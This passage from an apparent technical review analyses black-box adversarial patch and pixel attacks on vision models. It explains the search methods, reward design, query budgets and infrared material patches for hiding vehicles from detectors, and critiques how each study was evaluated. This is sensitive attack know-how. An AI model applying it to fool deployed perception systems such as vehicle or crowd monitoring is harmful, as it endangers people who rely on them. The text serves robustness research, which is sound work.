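| 1 | 6.69% | 93.31 | 20.05 / 31.88 | 0.861 / 0.983 | 88.8 | 91.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.88% | 93.12 | 24.79 / 59.06 | 0.873 / 1.000 | 121.3 | 107.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.88% | 93.12 | 24.80 / 59.29 | 0.874 / 1.000 | 121.6 | 107.3 |

For the first row, S = 20.05 + 31.88 + 20 × (0.861 + 0.983) = 88.8, and J = 0.5 × 93.31 + 0.5 × 88.8 = 91.1. Changing α from 1 to 0.5 weakened the attack by 0.2 points of mIoU but raised S by 32 points. Mean recall also changed little, from 9.90% to 10.36%.

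The infrared PSNR accounts for 27 of those 32 points. A value of 59 dB corresponds to a mean squared difference of about 0.08 on a 0–255 pixel scale, compared with about 42 at 32 dB. So the patch has almost vanished from the infrared image, and the attack now relies mostly on the visible one.

A patch with random position and colours already lowers the mIoU of Openress to 6.99%, and optimising for damage could lower it by only another 0.3 points. Adding stealth to the objective therefore had little damage to sacrifice, so the ablation does not show that stealth has little effect on damage in general. The same ablation on a model that resists random patches would be a much better test of how much stealth reduces the damage.

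Crowd counting provides a fairer test, since random patches do little there. On the counting model BL+IADM, a random patch raises the average error from 13.7 people to only 14.2. The weight ablation, apparently on the same model, gave these results:

| α used in the search | GAME(0) | GAME(3) | PSNR, visible / infrared | SSIM, visible / infrared | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6 | 68.8 | 25.3 / 28.1 | 0.979 / 0.979 | 92.6 |
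| 0.5 | 39.2 | 69.2 | 26.5 / 28.9 | 0.980 / 0.980 | 94.5 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 58.3 | 32.9 / 33.6 | 0.986 / 0.984 | 105.9 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 barely weakened the attack. GAME(0) fell by 0.4 people, which is less than the difference between this table's α = 1 result and the 40.6 that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for BL+IADM with the same weight. At α = 0.1 the attack was clearly weaker, with an error about nine people lower than at α = 1, though still more than twice the clean error.

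Setting α = 0.5 changed the segmentation patches greatly but the crowd patches little, because J adds quantities in unrelated units. At α = 0.5, one decibel of PSNR counts as much as one percentage point of mIoU in segmentation or one miscounted person in crowd counting. At α = 0.1, it counts as much as nine of either. If Li and colleagues had written mIoU as a fraction instead of a percentage, the same α would have given segmentation damage a hundredth of the weight. An α chosen for one task therefore has no particular meaning in another. Dividing each term by its typical range would help, although PSNR grows without bound as the patched image approaches the clean one.

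The crowd-counting figures also suggest that the search does not always find the highest-scoring patch. If E fell by about as much as GAME(0) did, the patches found at α = 0.1 would score roughly 1.5 points higher than those found at α = 0.5 when both are scored with α = 0.5.

S may not measure stealth at all. PSNR and SSIM average over the whole image, so a small patch scores well even if it is garish. The crowd patches have an SSIM of about 0.98 mainly because most of the image is unchanged. Halving a patch's area raises PSNR by 3 dB without making its colours any less conspicuous.

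### When the attacker sees only labels

mIoU depends only on the final label at each pixel, so an attacker with a reference map could use E_seg in a decision-based attack. Dense output helps here. A classifier's single label usually stays the same when a patch changes slightly, whereas among hundreds of thousands of pixel labels a few will often flip and show the attacker which way to go.

Chen and Shan built their decision-based attack on this idea. It starts from the clean image and accepts a change only if it lowers a "proxy index", a number computed from the label map. Decision-based attacks on classifiers often start with noise strong enough to make the label wrong, then weaken it for as long as the label stays wrong. This fails for segmentation because mIoU rises steadily as the noise weakens, with no clear point at which the attack stops working.

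They tried pixel accuracy and mIoU as the index, using random noise on PSPNet and SegFormer, and mIoU worked better. They attribute this to pixel accuracy counting wrong pixels without regard to class. That fits the pedestrian example, but the comparison also favoured mIoU because they judged both versions by it. The attack's formal objective uses the true labels, which an attacker limited to the model's output would not have. The clean prediction could again replace those labels.

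The full method, the Discrete Linear Attack, changes the whole image and is not a patch attack. It raises or lowers the brightness of every row, or every column, by 8 levels out of 255. It uses the first fifth of its queries to try random stripe patterns and the rest to try reversing the change in smaller and smaller blocks, keeping each reversal that lowers mIoU. On Cityscapes, 50 queries reduced PSPNet's mIoU from 77.83% to 2.14% and SegFormer's from 80.43% to 18.12%. The best of the seven attacks it was compared with, adapted from image classification, left PSPNet at 20.81% after the same number of queries.

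The stripes seem to contribute more to the attack than the search does. Ten queries, only two of which tried new stripe patterns, brought SegFormer down to 18.89%, and going from 50 queries to 200 lowered that score by only another third of a point. Replacing the block-by-block reversals with random updates weakened the attack by only 0.76 points at 200 queries. A useful control would be the average damage from a single random stripe pattern, with no selection.

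Chen and Shan also describe a problem they call perturbation interaction, in which one change causes a pixel to be misclassified and the next can make it correct again. They reduced the effect by choosing noise shapes that overlap less. A more recent attack addresses it in the score it tries to maximise.

### SegPAR

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) attacks segmentation by altering a small number of scattered pixels. This is also not a patch attack, since the pixels can lie anywhere in the image, but the attacker sees only predicted labels and has the same problem of scoring them. *SegPAR* maximises the share of labels that differ from the clean prediction and uses human annotations only to evaluate the finished attack, so a real attacker could compute everything the search needs.

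The attack adapts RFPAR, an earlier method from the same group for attacking classifiers and object detectors. A small neural network proposes pixels to alter and learns by reinforcement, receiving a reward for each proposal. When the reward stops improving, the search restarts from the best altered image, so changes accumulate.

#### The reward that counts failures as successes

When the attacker sees only labels, the reward in RFPAR becomes the number of pixels whose label changes between the current starting image and the new candidate, divided by a multiple of the number of altered pixels. This makes sense in the first round, when every changed label is a new error. In later rounds, a label can also change from one wrong class to another or back to the clean prediction. Here and in the table, "wrong" means different from the clean prediction.

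| Label before → after the new change | Standard reward | Discrepancy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original → wrong | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong → original | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong → a different wrong class | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong → the same wrong class | 0 | 0 |

Suppose earlier rounds have made 1,000 labels wrong. Candidate A makes 100 more wrong and changes no others. Candidate B makes 50 more wrong, switches 50 from one wrong class to another, and returns 300 to their original class. If both alter the same number of pixels, the standard reward is four times as large for B, because B changes 400 labels and A changes 100. The search therefore selects B, even though B leaves only 750 labels wrong and A leaves 1,100.

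Song and colleagues fix this with what they call the discrepancy reward. Let d be 1 at a pixel whose current label differs from the clean prediction and 0 elsewhere, and let d̂ be the same for the candidate. The reward is then proportional to

Σ (d̂ − d)

which gives +100 for A and −250 for B. Leaving aside the division by the number of altered pixels, these rewards add up over successive rounds to the total number of wrong labels, because each round's d̂ becomes the next round's d. Under the standard reward, a pixel could earn credit indefinitely by flipping back and forth.

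The same problem affects any patch attack that builds its patch in small steps and scores each step against the previous one. Li et al. and Cheng et al. avoid it by scoring every candidate against a fixed reference.

To test the discrepancy reward separately, Song and colleagues put it into three existing attacks and ran them on DeepLabv3 and PSPNet. Sparse-RS, a random search, gives the cleanest comparison because it altered 4.8 to 4.9% of the pixels under either reward. The discrepancy reward led to a lower mIoU in all six combinations of network and dataset. The difference was large on Pascal VOC, where DeepLabv3's mIoU fell to 0.258 instead of 0.423, and small on Cityscapes, where it fell to 0.152 instead of 0.172.

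The new reward made RFPAR more effective on ADE20K and Pascal VOC but less effective on Cityscapes, where DeepLabv3's mIoU was 0.210 with the new reward and 0.176 without it. Pixle, the third attack, also did slightly worse on Cityscapes with the new reward. Song and colleagues suggest that few proposals produce new errors in large images, so the stricter reward is often zero and the search stalls. RFPAR stopped after altering 3.6% of the pixels, compared with 4.5% without the new reward, which is consistent with this explanation. The attack may have done less damage partly because it changed fewer pixels.

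#### One search per class

SegPAR is also new in treating each class separately. The attack uses the clean label map from its first query to divide the image into one region per predicted class. For each region, the network outputs one map of where to alter pixels and three maps of whether to set red, green and blue to 0 or 255. The reward for each region depends only on the labels within it. RFPAR makes one proposal for the whole image, and its queries tend to go to a few large or easily changed areas. When both methods used the standard reward, the per-class version lowered the scores of most classes faster, including people, riders and traffic signs.

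Song and colleagues compared the complete attack with RFPAR and two other decision-based attacks, PointWise and SparseEvo, on 100 images per dataset. Each attack had 1,000 queries per image and aimed to alter about 5% of the pixels. PointWise and SparseEvo were designed for classifiers and need a definition of success, so the researchers set a threshold for the share of labels that had to change. The table gives mIoU, and for the three rivals it shows only the lowest value. SETR, like SegFormer, is a transformer.

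| Network | Cityscapes: clean | Best rival | SegPAR | ADE20K: clean | Best rival | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 0.798 | 0.176 | 0.101 | 0.377 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| PSPNet | 0.793 | 0.153 | 0.057 | 0.380 | 0.139 | 0.087 |
| SegFormer | 0.802 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.412 | 0.293 | 0.209 |
| SETR | 0.780 | 0.527 | 0.481 | 0.397 | 0.270 | 0.249 |

In these tests, SegPAR used 919 to 993 queries on average and altered 3.1 to 4.0% of the pixels, fewer than any rival in the same test. On Pascal VOC, it needed about 680 queries to lower DeepLabv3's score from 0.861 to 0.238. The comparison lacks a baseline that changes the same number of pixels, with positions and colours chosen at random. Setting 4% of an image's pixels to saturated colours is harmful even without a search, so the table shows that SegPAR searches better than its rivals, but not how much of the damage comes from searching.

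Song and colleagues also attacked networks with adversarial training. On Cityscapes, DeepLabv3 trained with a method called DDC-AT kept an mIoU of 0.428, compared with 0.101 without it. On Pascal VOC the same training helped little, and mIoU fell from 0.828 to 0.297. Halmosi and colleagues later reduced the pixel accuracy of DDC-AT networks to 0.04% or less on both datasets, using white-box noise over the whole image, so the Cityscapes result is not good evidence that the network is safe.

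The two transformers were the hardest to attack, and Chen and Shan also found SegFormer the most resistant of their five networks. Yuan and colleagues found the reverse for patches. The shape of the perturbation may explain the difference. A patch can completely fill several squares of a transformer's grid and influence the others through attention, while scattered pixels change only a small part of each square. SegPAR's results are therefore a poor guide to which networks a patch would fool, although SegPAR's reward would work just as well in a patch search.

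## How does differential evolution choose position and colour together?

Li and colleagues use differential evolution to generate new patches for the fitness function to rank. The method keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes new ones from the differences between existing ones, and retains those that score better. *Differential Evolution* (Storn and Price, 1997) presented it for functions that may be nonlinear and non-differentiable. It needs only a score for each candidate, so it suits an attacker who can query a model but can't compute its gradients.

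Researchers used differential evolution to search for position and colour together long before 2026. In *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017), each candidate lists the pixels to alter in a classifier's input, with two coordinates and three colour values per pixel. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) uses the same five numbers per pixel for a five-pixel attack and tries several ways of making new candidates. DevoPatch, the method in *Query-Efficient Decision-based* (2023), searches for patches over whole-number parameters and needs only the model's final labels. AP-PCO, the method of Li and colleagues, applies the joint search to a patch in a visible-infrared image pair.

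### The patch as a list of numbers

A candidate patch in AP-PCO is a vector

V = (x, y, r, R₁, G₁, B₁, …, R_n, G_n, B_n)

where (x, y) is the centre of the disc, r is its radius and the rest is a list of n colours. The method description includes r among the quantities to optimise, but in the experiments Li and colleagues set it by hand. That leaves 2 + 3n numbers for the search, or 32 when the list has ten colours.

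A disc with a radius of 40 pixels contains about 5,000 pixels, so choosing each pixel's colour separately would take about 15,000 numbers. AP-PCO instead goes through the pixels in order, cycling through a set of colours. With ten colours, pixels 0, 10 and 20 get the first colour, pixels 1, 11 and 21 get the second, and so on. The number of search dimensions therefore doesn't depend on the size of the patch. Each extra colour does add three dimensions, although Li and colleagues say the method produces a multi-coloured pattern without adding any.

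The drawback is that the patch can't contain a picture. If the algorithm goes through the disc row by row, the colours repeat every ten pixels along each row, and at a coarse scale the disc looks like one average colour with a fine texture. The attacker can't make the left half dark and the right half bright, or draw anything like the false context that Mirsky thinks his patches imitate. Any damage AP-PCO does must come from the patch's position, average colour and texture.

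The centre must satisfy

x ∈ [r, w − r], y ∈ [r, h − r]

in an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, which keeps the whole disc in view. In a 640 × 480 image with r = 40, x can run from 40 to 600 and y from 40 to 440, and the disc covers 1.6% of the image.

### One generation of the search

The search starts with a population of random patches. In each generation, every current candidate V_m faces one challenger. To make it, the algorithm picks three different candidates at random and combines them:

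V_mut = V_m1 + f · (V_m2 − V_m3)

This step is called mutation, and f is a scaling factor. Suppose that f = 0.5 and that each candidate has just three numbers, x, y and the red value of one colour. If the three candidates are (300, 220, 200), (350, 180, 40) and (310, 240, 120), then

V_mut = (300, 220, 200) + 0.5 · (40, −60, −80) = (320, 190, 160)

The new patch is 20 pixels further right and 30 pixels higher than the first candidate (y is measured down from the top), and it has less red. The changes in position and colour come from the same pair of candidates. If surviving patches further to the right tend to be darker, the differences between patches will tend to combine a move to the right with a darker colour, and the search will try that combination without being programmed to.

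The differences between candidates also set the step size. Early on, the candidates are scattered, so the steps are large. Once most of them have gathered around one position and one set of colours, the steps shrink and the search makes small adjustments. The attacker therefore doesn't have to choose a step-size schedule, but a population that gathers too early has trouble moving away.

Next comes binomial crossover, which mixes the mutated vector with the current candidate, number by number:

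V_trial(j) = V_mut(j) if rand(0, 1) ≤ CR or j = J_rand, otherwise V_m(j)

j is an index into the vector, CR is the crossover rate, and J_rand is a randomly chosen index that always takes the mutated value, so that the trial differs from the current candidate. In the example, if the current candidate is (400, 200, 90) and the trial takes x and red from the mutated vector, the trial is (320, 200, 160).

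The crossover rate, CR, determines how much the search changes position and colour together. On average, a trial takes 1 + (D − 1) · CR of its D numbers from the mutated vector. With D = 32, that is about 29 numbers at CR = 0.9 but only four at CR = 0.1. At the lower rate, only about a quarter of trials would move the patch. Li and colleagues give no value for CR or f.

Finally, the algorithm pastes the trial patch into both images, queries the model and computes the fitness. Whichever of the trial and its parent scores higher goes into the next generation, so the best score never falls. The search ends after 200 generations, or earlier if the population's mean fitness stays the same for ten consecutive generations. In the crowd-counting search that Li and colleagues illustrate, the patch centres start scattered and gradually gather where the crowd is densest.

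### Why search for both at once?

An attacker could instead find the best position for a fixed colour and then the best colour for that position. Li and colleagues argue that this can end in a poor local solution, because the value of a colour depends on where the patch is. They approximate the change in fitness as

ΔJ ≈ Σ_{(i,j)∈M} (∂J/∂X_ij) · δX_ij

where M is the area under the patch, ∂J/∂X_ij is how sensitive the fitness is to pixel (i, j), and δX_ij is how much the patch changes that pixel. Position decides which pixels are in the sum, and colour decides the size and direction of each change.

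A made-up example shows how a search for one attribute at a time gets stuck. Suppose these are the fitness values for two positions and two colours:

| | Pale patch | Dark patch |
|---|---|---|
| Beside a car | 10 | 4 |
| On the road | 6 | 15 |

An attacker who starts with a pale patch finds that the best position is beside the car. With the patch there, pale is also the best colour, so a search that changes position and colour one at a time stops at 10. Reaching 15 requires changing them together.

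A method that follows local gradients could stop at the same place, since every small change there makes the score worse. Differential evolution starts from many places and can make large moves, so it is more likely to find the dark patch on the road, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The formula explains why position and colour interact, but not how much the interaction matters for a real patch. It is a first-order approximation, accurate for small changes to pixels, whereas a patch replaces them completely. A joint search also may not be better than a search for position alone with the same number of queries, because it has more numbers to adjust.

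### One list of colours for two images

The patch also has to appear in the infrared image, which has only brightness. AP-PCO converts each colour to grey and then compresses the greys into a narrower range, so that the patch doesn't stand out. With the usual conversion, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, the colour (200, 40, 120) becomes a grey of 97 before compression. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), and a dark grey of (76, 76, 76) both become 76.

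Reusing the colours spares the search from finding extra numbers for the infrared image, but the attacker can't make a patch that is bright in one image and dark in the other. Li and colleagues tested how much this strategy limits the attack on a segmentation model. They don't name the model, but the results match those for SGFNet, one of their three segmentation networks.

| | mIoU | Mean recall | PSNR, visible | PSNR, infrared |
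|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.40% | 66.47% | – | – |
| Patch without colour reuse | 36.06% | 42.86% | 20.4 dB | 26.3 dB |
| Patch with colour reuse | 39.62% | 56.78% | 20.7 dB | 33.4 dB |

Colour reuse makes the mean squared change to the infrared image about a fifth as large, but it also weakens the attack. The patch lowers recall by 10 points with colour reuse and 24 without it. Li and colleagues describe the loss of attack strength as slight, which is fair for mIoU but not for recall. Their main experiments use colour reuse even though they set the fitness function to reward only damage, so an attacker who didn't care about being noticed could probably do more damage than their main results show.

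A real infrared camera of this kind measures heat, and a printed colour has no fixed relation to the heat its surface gives off. The compressed-grey rule is therefore convenient for digital images but does not model the camera. *CDUPatch* (2025), an attack on visible-infrared object detectors, replaces the rule with a mapping learned from paired visible and infrared photographs of boards printed with colour gradients. These pairs show how each printed colour looks in infrared.

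### How much damage comes from the search?

Li and colleagues tested AP-PCO on three tasks, using three pretrained models and 100 test images from one dataset for each. They used a radius of 40 pixels and ten colours for segmentation and crowd counting, and 30 pixels and two colours for image fusion. For comparison, they pasted in patches with random positions and colours.

#### Segmentation

| Model | mIoU: clean | Random patch | Optimised patch | Recall: clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
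|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openress | 24.41% | 6.99% | 6.69% | 31.63% | 10.64% | 9.90% |
| FEANet | 52.52% | 50.32% | 1.58% | 70.68% | 68.06% | 10.91% |
| SGFNet | 53.40% | 52.58% | 39.62% | 66.47% | 66.06% | 56.78% |

The results on FEANet are the strongest evidence that the search works. A random patch lowered its mIoU by 2 points and an optimised one by 51, so occlusion can explain very little of the damage. SGFNet kept most of its accuracy, losing 14 points to the optimised patch and less than 1 to the random one. The two networks have nearly the same clean score, and Li and colleagues don't explain why the optimised patch damages FEANet so much more.

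On Openress, a random patch caused 98% of the damage, so the search contributed almost nothing. The dataset has nine classes including the background, so labels unrelated to the image would get a mean recall of about 1/9, or 11%. A random patch had already reduced Openress to that level, which left the search little room to lower it further. FEANet fell that far only with an optimised patch.

It is strange that a random disc covering 1.6% of an image has this effect. Openress is more unusual than the other two models. Named OpenRSS in *Open-Vocabulary RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation*, it combines two large pretrained models, SAM for segmenting images and CLIP for matching images to text, so that it can label classes outside a fixed list. That design may be fragile, but two details in the reported figures suggest another possibility.

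The random patches were apparently not the same on all three models. On Openress their visible PSNR was 18.7 dB, compared with 21.5 and 21.3 on the others, which means almost twice the mean squared change. The visible SSIM was also lower than the patch alone should produce, at about 0.86 on all three models. In a 640 × 480 image, the dataset's usual size, a disc of radius 40 touches only about 2% of the small windows that SSIM averages over, so SSIM would stay above 0.95 even if all of those windows had the lowest possible score. Either the images were smaller than that, or something besides the patch had changed them, such as resizing or compression. If something else did change them, it had little effect on the scores of FEANet and SGFNet, but it may have lowered the score of Openress. Running the attack code with an empty patch would show whether the score on Openress still falls.

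#### Crowd counting

| Model | GAME(0): clean | Random patch | Optimised patch | GAME(3): clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BL+IADM | 13.70 | 14.20 | 40.55 | 28.64 | 29.32 | 63.68 |
| CAGNet | 11.15 | 11.41 | 21.05 | 23.37 | 23.56 | 34.31 |
| CFAFNet | 11.15 | 11.11 | 59.19 | 26.27 | 27.34 | 83.18 |

Random patches barely changed the total count on any of the three models, while optimised patches raised the average error by 10 to 48 people. This result is more consistent than the one for segmentation.

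However, the random patch doesn't control for how many people the patch hides. The search can move the patch to the densest part of the crowd, where the count would fall even if the model correctly counted everyone still visible. A random patch will usually land somewhere emptier. A better control would put a plain disc at the position the search chose, much as Cheng and colleagues do with their black patch. Hiding people probably isn't the whole explanation, though. It should have affected the three models similarly, since they were tested on the same scenes and had similar errors on clean images, but CFAFNet's error rose almost five times as much as CAGNet's.

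Li and colleagues also claim that the attack raised the error by about the same amount on every image, because the standard deviation of BL+IADM's error hardly changed, from 19.99 to 19.73 people. But the standard deviation can stay the same when the errors change by very different amounts. For example, if a model's errors on two images went from 0 and 40 people to 67 and 27, the mean would rise by 27 and the standard deviation would still be 20, even though one error grew by 67 and the other fell by 13. To support the claim, they would need to report the change for each image.

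#### Image fusion

The effects on fusion are so small that the authors' description of "strong attack performance" for all the models is hard to justify. PSNR fell most on Res2Fusion, from 15.84 dB on clean images to 15.00 dB, compared with 15.74 dB for a random patch. On MaeFuse it fell from 15.81 to 15.66 dB, and SSIM changed by about 0.01 on all three models. Correlation with the input images fell a little more noticeably on UNFusion, from 0.61 to 0.56, compared with 0.60 for a random patch.

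A small effect is plausible for this task. A fusion model mostly combines content from the same place in two images, so a patch has less chance to affect distant parts of the output than in segmentation. These metrics also average over the whole picture, which would hide a severe local error.

#### Earlier crowd-counting attacks

Li and colleagues compared AP-PCO with other patch methods only on BL+IADM. They adapted PAP and APAM, two crowd-counting attacks designed for ordinary colour images, to work with visible-infrared pairs. PAP raised GAME(0) from 13.70 to 14.98, APAM to 14.66, and AP-PCO to 40.55.

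The two rival methods hardly beat a random, unoptimised patch, which scored 14.20. That may mean colour-only methods don't work on paired images, as Li and colleagues conclude, but it could equally mean that the adaptation failed. They say only that they left each method's core optimisation unchanged, and don't report a matched patch size or computing budget. The comparison covers one model and one task, and shows only that these two adapted versions were weak, so it is a poor basis for ranking AP-PCO against other attacks in general.

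### Which image carries the attack?

Li and colleagues repeated the search with the patch in only one of the two images. The results again lack model names, but the rows for the two-image attack match those of BL+IADM for crowd counting, Openress for segmentation and Res2Fusion for fusion.

| Patch in | Crowd counting, GAME(0) | Segmentation, mIoU | Fusion, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible image only | 21.36 | 6.97% | 15.09 dB |
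| Infrared image only | 36.92 | 7.56% | 15.10 dB |
| Both images | 40.55 | 6.69% | 15.00 dB |

In crowd counting, the infrared patch alone added 23 people to the average error, which is 86% of what patching both images added. The visible patch alone added 8. The infrared patch's larger effect is surprising because AP-PCO makes that patch fainter by design. The likely reason is that BL+IADM relies heavily on heat to find people, especially in dark scenes. Patching both images added the most error, but less than the sum of the two patches' separate effects, so there is no sign that the patches reinforce each other.

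We can learn very little from the segmentation column, since all three scores are close to the 6.99% that random patches produced. Repeating the test on FEANet would have been far more useful. A faint patch in the infrared image alone lowers Openress's score to 7.56%, which is odd and is one more reason to run the empty-patch check.

### Patch size

Li and colleagues also tried three radii on BL+IADM. The table adds the share of a 640 × 480 image that each disc would cover.

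| Radius | Area covered | GAME(0) | Increase over clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.4% | 20.35 | 6.7 |
| 40 pixels | 1.6% | 25.81 | 12.1 |
| 80 pixels | 6.5% | 34.15 | 20.5 |

Each step quadruples the patch's area but less than doubles the added error. A small patch in the right place therefore adds more error per pixel than a larger one, as expected if the search puts it in the most sensitive spot first.

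These patches evidently had one colour, because the numbers for a radius of 40 are identical to those for a one-colour patch elsewhere in the paper. With ten colours, the same radius gave an error of about 40 people. The size results may not hold for the main set-up. Without a random patch at each radius, it is also unclear how much of the growth comes from hiding more of the crowd, especially for the largest disc, which is 160 pixels wide.

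### How many queries does it take?

Each generation needs one query per candidate. If the population has Q members and the search runs for all 200 generations, the attack makes Q queries for the starting population and 200Q for the trials, or 201Q per image. Li and colleagues don't report Q, so readers can't calculate the total from the paper. A population of 20 would mean 4,020 queries per image, and a population of 400, as in the one-pixel attack, would mean 80,400.

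That range runs from a few times SegPAR's budget of 1,000 queries to well over the 30,000 that Cheng and colleagues used. The number of queries could determine whether the attack is practical against an online service that charges for each request or limits how many a user can make. Each patch is made for a single image, so the attacker also needs the full number of queries again for every new scene.

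Early stopping ended about 12% of the crowd-counting searches, 60% of the segmentation searches and 21% of the fusion searches before generation 200. Since a trial replaces its parent only if it scores better, an unchanged mean over ten generations implies that no trial replaced its parent in that time. This can happen because the search has found an excellent patch, because no patch makes much difference, or because the candidates have become too similar to produce anything new. The high segmentation figure would make sense if many of those searches were on Openress, but Li and colleagues don't break it down by model. In crowd counting, most searches were still making at least small improvements when they reached the limit, so more generations might have produced stronger patches.

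### ColorFD: keeping the good half of a bad candidate

*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses differential evolution to hide aircraft in aerial images from object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling every pixel. Each aircraft gets four small, single-colour squares, and the search chooses their positions and colours together. Each square has two coordinates and three colour values, so the search optimises 20 numbers per aircraft.

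Their mutation rule has an extra term:

v_i = x_r1 + F · (x_best − x_i) + F · (x_r2 − x_r3)

Here x_i is the current candidate, x_best is the best one so far, F is the scaling factor, and the other candidates are chosen at random. The added term moves new candidates toward the best one, which usually speeds up the search but makes it more likely to converge too soon.

ColorFD also changes the selection step. An image may contain several aircraft, and the fitness is the sum of the detector's confidence in each, which the attacker wants to lower. Suppose the current candidate leaves confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, a total of 1.0, and the trial leaves 0.2 and 0.9, a total of 1.1. Ordinary selection would discard the trial, although it almost hides the first aircraft. ColorFD copies the trial's squares for that aircraft into the current candidate and tests the result. If the aircraft don't affect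 each other, the confidences become 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.3. Each such test takes another query, so a losing trial can add as many queries as there are aircraft.

AP-PCO couldn't use this trick as it stands, because it has only one patch and so nothing to exchange. An attack with several patches could, for example by giving each patch its own region of the segmentation map. The gains might be smaller, because a patch can change labels far away, so the regions would not be independent.

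Guo and colleagues also tried restricting the search to each aircraft's most sensitive areas, which they found by sliding coloured squares across it and recording how much the detector's confidence changed. The table shows the share of the 407 aircraft that each detector missed. Bbox-Att is an earlier patch attack that also uses differential evolution.

| Detector | Clean | Noise control | Bbox-Att | ColorFD | ColorFD, sensitive areas only |
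|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3u | 4.7% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 71.5% | 78.9% |
| YOLOv5u | 1.5% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9% | 11.3% | 49.6% | 95.1% | 88.2% |

The noise control did little damage, so most of the effect comes from the optimisation. Restricting the search improved the attack on the two YOLO detectors but weakened it on Faster R-CNN. Guo and colleagues think this is because Faster R-CNN works in two stages and its final confidences are a poor guide to what matters in the first stage. Probing every aircraft also takes many queries. Another version uses fewer by finding the sensitive areas once for a type of aircraft and reusing them. On twin-engine jets, it beat the unrestricted search on all three detectors.

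They report that results vary between runs because differential evolution is random, and that some images needed several attempts before the attack worked well. This weakness probably affects AP-PCO as well. A fair query count should include the failed attempts.

### MEC-Patch: when the patch is made of materials

In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) address the link between the visible and infrared patches by searching for materials instead of colours. They also attack an object detector, this time for vehicles, but search with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, instead of differential evolution.

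A candidate has three parts. The first is the patch's position relative to the vehicle's bounding box, which keeps the patch on the same part of the vehicle when the vehicle moves or changes size. The second is the outline, which is set by two numbers and ranges from a circle to an elongated oval. The third is the set of materials that fill the interior, which is divided into rings and sectors like a dartboard. Each cell holds the number of a material from a library of 26. Each material has a known colour and a known emissivity, which measures how well a surface gives off heat. Aluminium foil has an emissivity of 0.04 and rubber 0.90.

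This encoding is a poor match for the mutation step in AP-PCO. Subtracting one red value from another gives a meaningful change in colour, but subtracting material 4 from material 9 is meaningless unless the library is in a sensible order. The crossover and mutation operators that Huang and colleagues name were also designed for ordinary numbers, so the library's order may affect their search too.

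NSGA-II also treats attack strength, stealth and patch area as separate goals. It keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on all three, so it doesn't need a weight like AP-PCO's α. But Huang and colleagues then choose the candidate with the strongest attack, which loses much of the balance between the three goals. Their published settings of 60 candidates, 80 generations and 15 test views per candidate mean evaluating about 72,000 image pairs to produce a patch that they can reuse on other images.

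On YOLOv5 and the DroneVehicle dataset, the optimised patch made the detector fail on 77.7% of vehicles, compared with 8.8% for a random patch. The patch could cover up to 30% of the vehicle's box, so the result is weak evidence of what a patch covering 1.6% of a street scene could do.

To simulate the infrared image, they take the brightness of a surface at absolute temperature T to depend on εσT⁴, where σ is a physical constant. Warmer weather then brightens every material by the same factor and leaves the contrast between them intact, which is their reason for expecting the patch to work across seasons. But a surface that emits little heat reflects a lot of it from its surroundings. Including the reflection gives

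εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT_env⁴

where T_env is the temperature of the surroundings. Suppose a car is at 300 K (27 °C) and everything around it is at 290 K. The simple formula makes rubber 22 times as bright as aluminium foil, while the fuller one makes it only 12% brighter. At equal temperatures the contrast disappears. Huang and colleagues mention reflection but assume that a vehicle's own radiation dominates, which can't be right for foil in a case like this. A surface that faces a cold sky would show more contrast, so the patch might work on a car's roof and fail on its door.

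## How do random search and estimated gradients build a patch?

Differential evolution works best when a patch has few adjustable parts. AP-PCO, the attack by Li and colleagues, has only 32 numbers to set because it repeats ten colours across the disc. An attacker who chooses every pixel separately must set thousands, and two other approaches can handle that many. Random search changes part of the patch and keeps the change if the score improves. Gradient estimation scores many small trial changes and combines the results into a single step. Researchers have tried both on patches for classifiers, object detectors, depth models and optical-flow models. The patch-attack papers discussed below report no tests on segmentation, so they offer only indirect evidence about it.

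### Patch-RS: keep any change that helps

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) presents several random-search attacks on image classifiers. One alters scattered pixels, and Song and colleagues used it to test their reward. Another, Patch-RS, makes a new patch for each image and searches for both the patch's position and its pixel values.

The attacker needs the classifier's score for every class and tries to reduce the margin

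L = f_y − max_{r≠y} f_r

where f_y is the score of the correct class and the second term is the highest score of any other class. When L falls below zero, the classifier gives the wrong label and the search stops. Until then, Patch-RS makes one random change at a time, queries the model, and keeps the change only if L has fallen.

Patch-RS starts with a black square and paints 1,000 smaller squares over it at random. Each has one of eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue to either zero or full. It then changes the pixels by painting one more square at a time in one of these colours. On a 20 × 20 patch, that square is about 13 pixels wide at first, about 3 pixels wide after 500 of 10,000 steps, and finally a single pixel. Near the end, Patch-RS instead changes one colour channel of one pixel at a time.

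To move the patch, the search draws a horizontal and a vertical shift at random, each between −h and h pixels, with

h = 0.75 · s · (1 − i/N)

where s is the width of the image, i is the number of the current step and N is the query limit. On an image 224 pixels wide, the patch can move up to 168 pixels at the start, 84 halfway through and 17 when a tenth of the queries remain. The search therefore explores the whole image first, then settles in one area and refines the pixels there.

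Each step of Patch-RS changes either the position or the pixels, not both. The search can therefore miss a position that would be better only with different colours, a problem that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid. Large changes early in the search should reduce this risk, since the pixels are not yet closely fitted to one position.

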